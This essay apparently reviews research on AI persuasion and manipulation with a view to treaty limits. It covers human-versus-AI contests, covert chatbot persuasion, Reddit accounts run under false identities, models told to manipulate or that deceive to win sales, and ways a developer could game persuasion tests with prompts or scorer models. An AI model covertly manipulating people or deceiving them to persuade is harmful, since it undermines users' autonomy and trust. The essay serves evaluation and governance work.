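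The researchers instructed AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to argue from facts and evidence. They recruited increasingly strong human opponents, starting with ordinary people from Prolific and then the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Next came 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

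| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 lay people | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 more per conversation, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 more per conversation, 8 hours' paid research, choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
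| 43 of the debaters after coaching | As before, with about £10 more per conversation and 8 further hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI also outperformed the best individual human persuader in the first two experiments. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each person, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

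During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

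Comparing the leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points may understate how much the coaching helped, because the researchers calculated them differently. For the 4.6, they compared the debaters with AI's average over three experiments, while for the 4.1 they compared them with AI in the same experiment. When both leads are calculated within the same experiment, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. A treaty would need to specify the calculation, because inspectors could get either 4.6 or 6.0 from the same debaters' conversations.

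### What happened at human speed

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, and their replies averaged 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

Delaying the messages was easy, but the models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers corrected the limit every day. If the debaters' average is E, and the AI has averaged M words over a share p of the planned conversations, the limit for the remaining ones is (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p). For example, if the goal is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the new limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51 if the model keeps to it. The slowed AI ended up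 averaging 55 words and 92 seconds.

The slowed AI had no lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, while the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. The same models, without retraining, either beat champion debaters or matched them, depending on how the researchers delivered the models' messages.

The researchers think the advantage comes from the amount of information in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. People also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of its warmth fell only about half as much.

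This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't quite isolate the effect of the claims. The restriction changed length, speed and content together, and a person who waits a minute and a half for each reply also has more time to think of objections. Although the slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, the AI still wrote more. Its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and theirs 4.7, so it wrote roughly 350 words per conversation to their 280.

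The contest's rules also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers would be faster. Some of AI's lead over "experts" therefore comes from the experts lacking their usual tools, and negotiators who wanted to compare AI with experts would have to agree on which tools the experts may use.

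Speech might narrow the gap too, since reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people discuss feminism aloud with an AI, and opinions became more favourable to feminism even when the AI had no side to argue. But every participant talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a human speaker would have done better.

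### From opinions to donations

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's advantage extends to getting people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after talking with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The choice of charity favoured the canvassers, because their firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023.

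The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group's, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, so the researchers state that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is rough, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If their true effect was near the top of that range, AI's advantage would be closer to two to one. The ratio also compares only the increases, and total donations presumably differed by a smaller ratio.

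Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI beat the professionals but thinks the researchers substantially overstated the result, because giving away part of an unexpected pound may reveal little about real donations. The objection is fair, and the researchers themselves call the stakes low. Street fundraisers typically ask for a monthly payment from someone's own bank account, and nobody has tested whether AI is better than they are at getting people to agree to one.

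An earlier study gives another reason not to assume that a lead in changing opinions carries over to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling a model to rely on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points.

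The team compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment and eight sets of instructions in the other, so it could have missed a moderate link between changing people's opinions and getting them to act. Still, a limit on opinion change might not restrict the models that are best at getting people to act.

### Two standards that are far apart

In text conversation with strangers, AI has passed the human-expert standard. A treaty that banned the release of any model above that standard would cover models already on the market in October 2025, when the experiments reported in June 2026 began. States that adopted it would have to withdraw or exempt those models. Published tests also lag development, as Linch points out, so newer models may be further ahead of human experts.

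The experts in this result were debaters and canvassers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. A friend or a doctor might also do better, since people already trust them. The study's participants were volunteers in paid online surveys, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently. A government that wanted to keep its models legal could argue, with some justification, that nobody had yet compared them with the right experts.

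OpenAI's former critical level, a model that could make "almost anyone" act against their natural interest, is a much higher standard than persuading better than people do. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. That is a large lead, but more than half of the opponents still did not support the policy, even though doing so only meant moving a slider. These results are far from showing that AI can make almost anyone do something that harms them.

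Part of the explanation is that human experts are not very persuasive in absolute terms. Champion debaters with weeks of notice and the chance to win £1,000 moved opinion by about 8 points out of 100. A model can easily beat them and still barely change most people's opinions. Drafters who wanted a limit between "expert" and "almost anyone" would have no human group to use as a benchmark, so they would have to choose a number.

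### What makes a model persuasive

Treaty drafters would also need to know what raises the score. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments varied the model's size, post-training, instructions and the information it had about the person. The table gives the average gain from each change, in points on a 100-point scale.

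| What the researchers compared | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o with its August 2024 version, which differ only in post-training | 3.5 |
| Open models with and without a second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Commercial models with and without that second model | 0.6 |
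| Open models with and without training on 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Models with and without information about the person | 0.4 |
| A conversation with a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Model size affects persuasiveness less than one might expect. The researchers estimate that a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones in 2025 would be about 3.2 points more persuasive. One OpenAI model improved by slightly more than that between two versions, apparently without OpenAI trying to make it more persuasive. So although computing power is much easier to measure than persuasion, a cap on it would be a poor substitute for a persuasion limit.

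Personalisation also had little effect, and no method of tailoring messages to a person's profile added more than a point. The Athens Roundtable's idea of prohibiting "superhuman persuasion" that rests on psychological profiling would therefore miss most of what made messages persuasive in these experiments.

At each turn, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, the second model predicts which one would change the person's mind most, and the person sees only that one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model.

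In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that extra training can make even tiny open models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. This worries people because anyone can download a small open model. The experiments support a narrower claim, because training the open models to imitate successful conversations gave no clear benefit. The gain came from the scorer, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with known results. A laptop alone would not have been enough, though somebody with similar data could presumably train an open model to do the scoring.

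The scorer is awkward for an inspector because it leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. A state could submit Llama for testing, pass at 6 points, and then run the same file with a scorer and reach 9. Persuasion trials produce conversations labelled with how far each one shifted someone's opinion, which would be useful data for training a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most of the transcripts from the June 2026 experiments, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models.

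The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers also combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training they could identify, and estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

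The models don't seem to have won by lying. When the team told a large Llama model to invent information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. People were also very bad at noticing them in the June 2026 experiments, where the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the other person felt lied to. A ban on deception might improve what people learn from these conversations, but it probably wouldn't make a model much less persuasive.

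### The comparison with campaign advertising

Comparing AI with a campaign advert is cheaper than comparing it with a debating champion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) compared seven models with adverts in two experiments on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants in the United States should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. A 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing for this raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3 points on average.

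On the second question, about the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, against 13.6 for AI. The AI advantage is probably real on both questions, but the comparison favoured the chatbot. It typically wrote more than 600 words over seven exchanges, while the human advocate had a minute at most and couldn't respond to the viewer. The experiment shows that talking to a chatbot is more persuasive than watching an advert, but it didn't test chatbots against people in conversation.

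The comparison between models is more useful for a treaty. In the team's second experiment, from November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. These averages are imprecise because the effects differed a lot between topics, but the models ranked in the same order on both questions.

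The models' ranking depended on their instructions. When Chen and colleagues just told the models to persuade, GPT-5 came first with 20.4 points and Claude scored 17.4. When they used the instructions about facts and evidence that had worked best in 2025, Claude rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 dropped to 11.0. An inspector who used only the second set would have recorded about half the score GPT-5 could reach. The June 2026 experiments used that set for every model in the opinion contests, including GPT-5.4, so their results may understate AI's lead over the human experts.

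Both studies measured changes in opinion. Asking observers who argued better can give a different answer. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on 192 debates between AI systems and 13 computer science students. Paid judges who read extracts ranked all nine AI systems above every student, but the students were competitive according to a program that tracked which claims each side had conceded or withdrawn. Neither method measures whether anyone changed their mind, so neither could replace a trial, but the conflicting results are a reason not to let a panel of readers decide whether a model is "better than a human".

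### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2025 study again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In the expert contest, 2,782 people rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation after about four and a half months.

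Some changes in belief may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

How much the fading matters depends on what a treaty is meant to prevent. A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election needs its effect to last only a few days. For slower harms, such as a lasting loss of trust in a country's institutions, a single conversation looks much less dangerous, though nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Measuring persuasion after a long delay would also make a limit set as a multiple of the experts' effect unreliable. After ten months the experts' effect is close to zero, so almost any measurable AI effect would be a large multiple of it.

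### What happens outside the experiment

All of these experiments paid people to sit through the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Another group used a normal chatbot throughout and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

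The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people never saw the subject come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Even among people who received an argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert mentions were a weak treatment because they were short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

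Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, had suggested in September that turning persuasive ability into real influence might be harder than having it, and this experiment supports him. The result complicates a capability limit, because the circumstances in which people met the argument changed its effect tenfold. A score from conversations with paid participants shows roughly the most a model can do with an attentive listener.

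The experiment may understate what a determined state could achieve. Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot restrained and used only instructions, with no extra training for persuasion. Even so, users rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. That would deter a company with competitors, but it would matter less to a government that controlled the only chatbot its citizens could use, or one that didn't mind if people noticed the bias.

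AI does better where people come looking for an argument. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. But they used false identities, including that of a rape victim, so the ranking reflects invented experience as well as skill in argument. A diplomat or voter who has not asked for a debate is harder to persuade.

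Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. But Linch defines persuasion very broadly, including building relationships and starting new ideologies, which no text trial covers. The absence of visible effects should count as some evidence against superhuman persuaders, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to see, and researchers struggle to detect the effects of even ordinary political advertising.

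AI may have more influence when its opinion is part of the help it gives. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. On several judgement calls with two defensible answers, a coin flip decided which one the agent would make an honest case for. The specialists chose the agent's side 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their decisions afterwards. The study had no human colleague for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI is better at this than people are. A test that measures views on a political question before and after a chat would miss this kind of influence.

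## Why the same model gets different persuasion scores

Changing the instructions cut GPT-5's persuasion score almost in half. If a treaty set its cap between the two scores, the model would fail one inspector's test and pass another's without either inspector making a mistake. Drafters therefore need to know why scores vary and which causes they could remove by recruiting more people for the tests.

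A simple equation separates the causes:

y = m + c + i + e

Here y is the effect that testers observe, and m is the model's average effect across all the situations the treaty covers. The context term, c, is how much a test's topic, country, outcome, comparator or instructions raise or lower the effect for any model. The interaction, i, is how much better or worse this particular model does in that context than m and c would predict. Sampling error, e, comes from chance differences in who takes part.

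Suppose model A averages 8 points and model B averages 6. Tax is an easy topic that adds 2 points for any model, and B is unusually good at arguing about tax, which adds another 3. Even with no sampling error, B scores 11 on tax and A scores 10, although A is more persuasive overall. When testers compare two models in the same test, the 2-point topic effect (c) cancels out but B's 3-point advantage (i) remains, and when they compare one model with a fixed limit, both effects remain.

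### One model in nine studies

The DeepMind experiments show how much a single model's score can vary with context. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro across three countries, covering public policy, finance and health. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake part of a bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger but riskier, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

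The table gives the odds ratio for each version of the AI compared with the one-sided flashcards. The first figure is for "explicit steering", where the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, and the second is for "non-explicit steering", where it had only a hidden goal. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
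| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Switched sides | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The same model's odds ratio ranged from 4.76 down to 0.73, where it was less persuasive than a set of cards. Much of the difference between finance and health comes from the cards the AI was compared with. The finance cards strengthened the existing preference of only 17% of the people they agreed with, while the health cards did so for 58%. The explicitly steered AI did so for 49% in finance and 59% in health. Its odds ratio was therefore much higher in finance (4.76) than in health (1.04), even though it strengthened preferences more often in health.

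The researchers suggest that the health cards worked well because they were written as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. A state that wanted its model to pass a treaty test would have an obvious reason to propose comparing it with well-written leaflets.

The cards are only part of the explanation. The AI also got fewer people to switch sides in health than in finance, and participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive when it discussed health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model more cautious about health.

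A model's score depends on which outcome is measured, too. In finance, the explicitly steered AI more than tripled the odds that people would switch funds but had no clear effect on whether they asked to see a financial adviser. The rule for counting a change of opinion can also affect the score. In the policy studies, people counted as persuaded only if they switched sides, so a move from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counted, but a move from 10 to 45 did not.

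Instructing the model to manipulate people made a difference on some subjects but not others. In health, 55% of people switched supplements after talking to the AI with this instruction, compared with 41% for the version without it. On policy, the two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome, although the instructed version used manipulative tactics far more often. An inspector who tested only policy would have missed the effect found in health.

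Individual tactics didn't consistently predict success either. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

The tactic counts are uncertain. The AI judge that produced them matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult cases.

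### Differences between countries and audiences

Results differed between countries on all four outcomes in all three subjects. India differed significantly from Britain or America in 22 of 24 tests. Britain and America were more alike. The paper's text says 9 of 14 comparisons between them showed no significant difference, but its full table lists 12 comparisons, of which 7 showed none.

In health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an existing view but more likely to sign a petition, ask for advice or give up money. A treaty body might therefore judge India resistant to persuasion if it measured opinions, but receptive if it measured actions.

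These tests pooled everyone in a country, including the people who read the cards. They show that Indian participants responded differently to the exercise as a whole, but not whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed in India. Comparing the AI group with a control group in the same country would cancel out any general readiness to sign petitions. The researchers also adapted the policies, funds and payments to each country, which may explain some of the difference.

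Audiences within a country can also change. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who learned about AI by role-playing a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by one. If 40% of people without this lesson would be persuaded, about 28% of people with it would be. A model's score could therefore fall below a treaty limit because schools had started teaching children about chatbots, then rise above it again if testers recruited people who had not been taught.

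### What a bigger trial can fix

Sampling error is the only one of the equation's four parts that shrinks as a trial recruits more people, and halving it takes four times as many. It can hide important changes. Google's own safety test found no statistically significant gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the odds of belief change in that test roughly doubled. They think the newer model was probably more persuasive.

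Testers can reduce the error from differences between topics only by using more topics. Suppose individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the road toll example, and a model's true effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points. If testers put n people in each group and spread them evenly over k randomly chosen topics, the standard error of the model's average effect is √(4²/k + 2 × 25²/n). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

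| Design | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people per group, one topic | 4.3 | ±8.4 points |
| 50,000 people per group, one topic | 4.0 | ±7.8 points |
| 500 people per group, 20 topics | 1.8 | ±3.6 points |

Recruiting a hundred times as many participants barely improves the estimate if they all discuss the same topic. Spreading the original 1,000 participants over 20 topics cuts the margin of error by more than half at little extra cost. The 4-point figure is invented, but the pattern holds whenever topics differ substantially. Testers also need to draw the topics at random from an agreed list, because a developer who chose them could pick ones on which its model does badly.

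Testers can't average away the choice of comparator or outcome in the same way. The mean of a donation test and an opinion test describes neither, so a treaty would have to specify which to use. Elicitation poses a different problem. A capability limit concerns the most a model can do, and weak instructions push the score below that maximum by the same amount however many people take part in the trial.

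Combining published studies doesn't solve the problem either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, drew 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with a total of 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which could easily be chance. But about 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average hides cases where AI did better or worse than humans.

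The three researchers tested whether the model, the subject and the format (a conversation or a single message) explained this variation. None of these had a clear effect alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, and conversation gave AI an advantage of about half a standard deviation over single messages.

That explanation rests on an analysis that estimated six quantities from 12 results and warns that it may fit noise. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. Every GPT-3 comparison used a single message and every Claude comparison used a conversation, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the format. Researchers have to give many models the same tests to separate the two.

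### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Measuring persuasion with human participants is expensive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 25,982 American adults to compare 24 models, even though each person read at most one message. Automated tests are much cheaper because another AI model plays the participant, or a program scores the text.

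In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same fifteen models, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tests involve honest persuasion, such as convincing a simulated person to eat less meat or making a text more persuasive. Others require manipulation, such as MakeMePay, in which the model plays a con artist who asks for money, and MakeMeSay, the codeword game that xAI uses.

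The researchers compared how the tests ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means the orders are reversed. The average correlation was 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement. When the researchers split each test's items in half, eight of the nine tests gave consistent rankings across both halves. The average of 0.25 is for those eight, and correcting for the remaining noise raised it only to 0.29. The interaction between model and test in the equation is therefore large.

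Most of the agreement between tests came from the weaker models, which ranked near the bottom on most of them. Among the five frontier models, the average correlation was 0.00. Five models are few to rank, but they are the ones that would matter most for a treaty.

The five honest persuasion tests agreed moderately with one another (0.56), while the three reliable manipulation tests did not agree with each other or with the rest. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts.

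Some of the agreement between the tests' rankings may reflect general capability rather than persuasive skill. One of the honest tests ranked the models much as general tests of knowledge and instruction-following did, with a correlation of 0.90. When the researchers removed the influence of general capability from all the rankings, the average correlation between them fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), an earlier study, found even less agreement. It tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including bargaining, debate and sales, and mainly measured how often the models manipulated rather than how well the manipulation worked. Across the first five settings, the average rank correlation was 0.055, and the model that was most manipulative in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

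With only six models, each of those correlations has a standard error of roughly 0.45, so the true agreement could still be moderate. The study's findings about what provokes manipulation are more useful. When Zaman and colleagues had models sell products, product quality affected manipulation most, because an honest description of a defective product would lose the sale. In bargaining, a heavy penalty for lying nearly eliminated it in five models but barely changed it in Llama 3.3 70B, a difference that a test with no penalty would not have shown.

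### When a model refuses to persuade

Refusals are one reason automated tests disagree. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, so its score doesn't measure how well it would play. When the researchers left out refused and empty attempts, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

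Some refusals are harder to spot. In one test, each model had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued for the falsehood, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

A score of this kind is roughly willingness multiplied by ability. If corrections never convince anyone of the falsehood, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that always complied and had the median success rate would score 63%, nearly twice as much, despite being clearly worse at the task. The 91% may somewhat overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since the claims it agreed to support could have been the easier ones.

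A model's willingness to persuade can also change quickly. Kowal and colleagues asked models to persuade people of clearly harmful things, such as joining in violence. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% of the time at its high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried at either setting. The rate for Google's models also rose and fell from one release to the next.

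A capability limit has to cover what a model can do without its safeguards, so it must use the ability figure. The combined score is more informative for ordinary users, who get the model with its safeguards in place. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from persuasive success. They note that developers can measure ability by testing a model before its final safety training.

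They also want evaluators to use several tasks that match the risk, state what they asked the model to do, and report how closely the scores follow general capability. Where possible, evaluators should use more than one judge or simulated person and check the results against human judgements. These rules are sensible for a treaty body too, but they would produce several scores, and negotiators would still have to decide how many high scores amount to a breach.

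### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

An automated test of persuasion is useful only if the simulated person changes its mind when a real one would. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. They then had six AI models each try to reproduce every participant's final answers from a description of that person's background and personality.

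When the models knew a participant's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias towards one side. Their typical error was still between 0.6 and 0.8 of a step on a scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" in four steps. Without the real starting opinions, all six failed, and details of background and personality didn't consistently help. So a treaty body would still have to survey real people.

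The simulated people also changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and their reactions didn't predict which comments real people would find convincing. This is a serious flaw in a test of persuasion. If the harm comes from a few people changing their minds a lot, a simulation that shows many small changes instead could estimate the average change correctly and still miss the danger.

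Models seem even less accurate at judging whether an individual was persuaded. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where the original poster says publicly whether a reply changed their view. The models read each reply and judged whether it had. Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and the models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Predicting whether a stranger will change their mind is hard for anyone, but the models agreed with one another much more than with the humans, which suggests that they share the same mistakes. Adding more simulated people would not remove those mistakes.

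Choosing a different simulated person can change which model looks most dangerous. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading models and a trivial program could persuade several kinds of simulated target. The program only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. It ranked second out of six against one ordinary AI target and first against another. In one conversation, it moved the target's belief from 3% to 92%.

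The same program came last against a different kind of target, which Moore and colleagues built with an explicit network of connected beliefs that each argument could strengthen or weaken. An AI judge rated this target's behaviour about as human-like as real participants' behaviour. But the target was only slightly better than the ordinary AI targets at reproducing what particular people did, and the team had to build a separate network for each topic.

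Simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with AI, the share of Gemini's replies that contained manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Simulations might help testers choose which models and prompts to try on people first. But they are not yet good enough to show that a model is within the limit, because a model that fails to persuade simulated people may still persuade real ones.

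### Harms that researchers cannot test

Simulation is most tempting where researchers can't experiment on people. Kowal and colleagues measured only whether models would attempt to persuade on topics such as terrorism, because testing whether they succeed would be unethical. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test higher-stakes topics, such as deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible.

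A treaty aimed at severe harm would therefore have to extrapolate from experiments on milder persuasion. The DeepMind results give little confidence in such extrapolation, because success in any one of finance, health or policy did not predict success in the other two. If a score for investment funds doesn't predict one for supplements, it is a poor guide to terrorist recruitment. The scores could overstate or understate the danger. Most people presumably resist appeals to violence more firmly than appeals to try a new supplement, but a lonely or angry minority may be much easier to persuade than a typical paid volunteer.

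Rare successes would also be hard to detect, even without ethical obstacles. If a model could recruit one person in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Experiments that try to help participants are easier to justify, and researchers have already used AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories. But a model's ability to correct false beliefs with evidence may not match its ability to create them without evidence.

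## How a persuasion limit could be written as a testable rule

Negotiators could remove some of this variation by writing the test into the treaty. The numbered clause below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government has proposed it. It caps a model's effect at 15 points on a 100-point opinion scale. In this example, the model under test has a true effect of 13 points, so it complies, but inspectors can only estimate that effect from a trial. Real models are close to this level. In the June 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinion by 13.9 points.

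Regulators in older industries often limit risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that US aviation authorities allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. AI companies mostly limit capabilities instead. The main reason, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) adds that a capability threshold must correspond closely to the harm people fear. Nobody has linked 15 points, or any other score, to a stolen election, so the number would be a political compromise.

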